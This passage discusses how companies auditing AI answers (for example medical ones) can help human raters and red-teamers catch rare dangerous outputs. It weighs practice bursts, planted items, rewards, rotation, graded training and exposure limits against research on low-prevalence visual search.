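Adding known items is the most thoroughly tested remedy for people missing rare faults, and it has had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

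A company could copy this by starting each audit session with 40 practice answers, half of them dangerous. That would require 40 gold labels and perhaps an hour of reading. The extra false alarms could be a bigger burden. If the physician's false alarm rate on the 890 passed answers rose from 2% to 4%, she would flag about 17 more safe answers, which is more than the number of dangerous ones. A second physician would have to check everything she flagged, or the audit would overstate the danger.

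Mixing planted answers in with the ordinary ones gives raters more to read. Raising the dangerous share of those 890 from under 2% to 10% would take about 81 planted answers, and even at 10%, untrained people searching images can miss 40% of targets or more. Raising it to 50% would take 858, almost doubling the work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases led to no more cancer detections than having two people read each case, which also adds work. Bainbridge warned against faking failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Telling raters afterwards which items were planted should reduce that problem.

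Paying more for rare finds is another option. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, though rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. In an evaluation, a bonus like this would tempt people to flag doubtful answers, so the company would again need someone to confirm the flags.

Rotation means moving people between difficult answers, ordinary ones and other work. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An hour a day on ordinary answers would take an eighth of a physician's time. If the answers are a random sample and she doesn't see the judge's verdicts, that hour also provides the audit, so the company should be paying for much of that time anyway. But practice without feedback may do little for her skill, so she should later learn where other physicians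 disagreed with her.

Frequent rotation has a drawback, because people need time to get into a task. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Rotation also exposes more people to disturbing material without reducing the total exposure, and some of them may cope worse than the person they relieve.

Training levels, as in Gravity Spy, give beginners easier work first, mainly to keep them from leaving. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same approach for disturbing material, with training sets that gradually become more severe. To do this, a company would have to give some easy items to beginners instead of the machine and make gold labels for every level.

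Rules learned at each level can also narrow what people report. In experiments by Ogunseye and colleagues, people who had learned explicit rules tended to describe an unfamiliar object more by the features it lacked, such as blue wings, than by what was new about it, while people who had learned from examples kept looking more widely. A medical red team could therefore teach beginners with varied examples of dangerous answers as well as a checklist.

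Limits on exposure are easiest to justify when the harm is severe and easy to recognise. If a team must read 64 disturbing replies a day and nobody may read more than 16, it needs four people instead of one, though each has most of the day free for other work. The team can also reduce what each reply shows. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring the idea of turning realistic images into drawings. A drawing may hide a detail that matters to the verdict, so the reader needs a way to see the original. A company that tries this should measure both distress and accuracy.

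An afternoon a week for open exploration takes a tenth of a red-teamer's paid time, and she may find nothing. The best reasons for it are that it preserves her own judgement about where to look and lets her practise inventing attacks, which she no longer does if an agent plans them all. Volunteers want to discover something, which suggests that exploration could also help keep people in the job, although paid staff may care more about wages and hours. The company should assess this time by the new kinds of fault she finds over several months, because a weekly target for successful attacks would push her back towards the ones she already knows.
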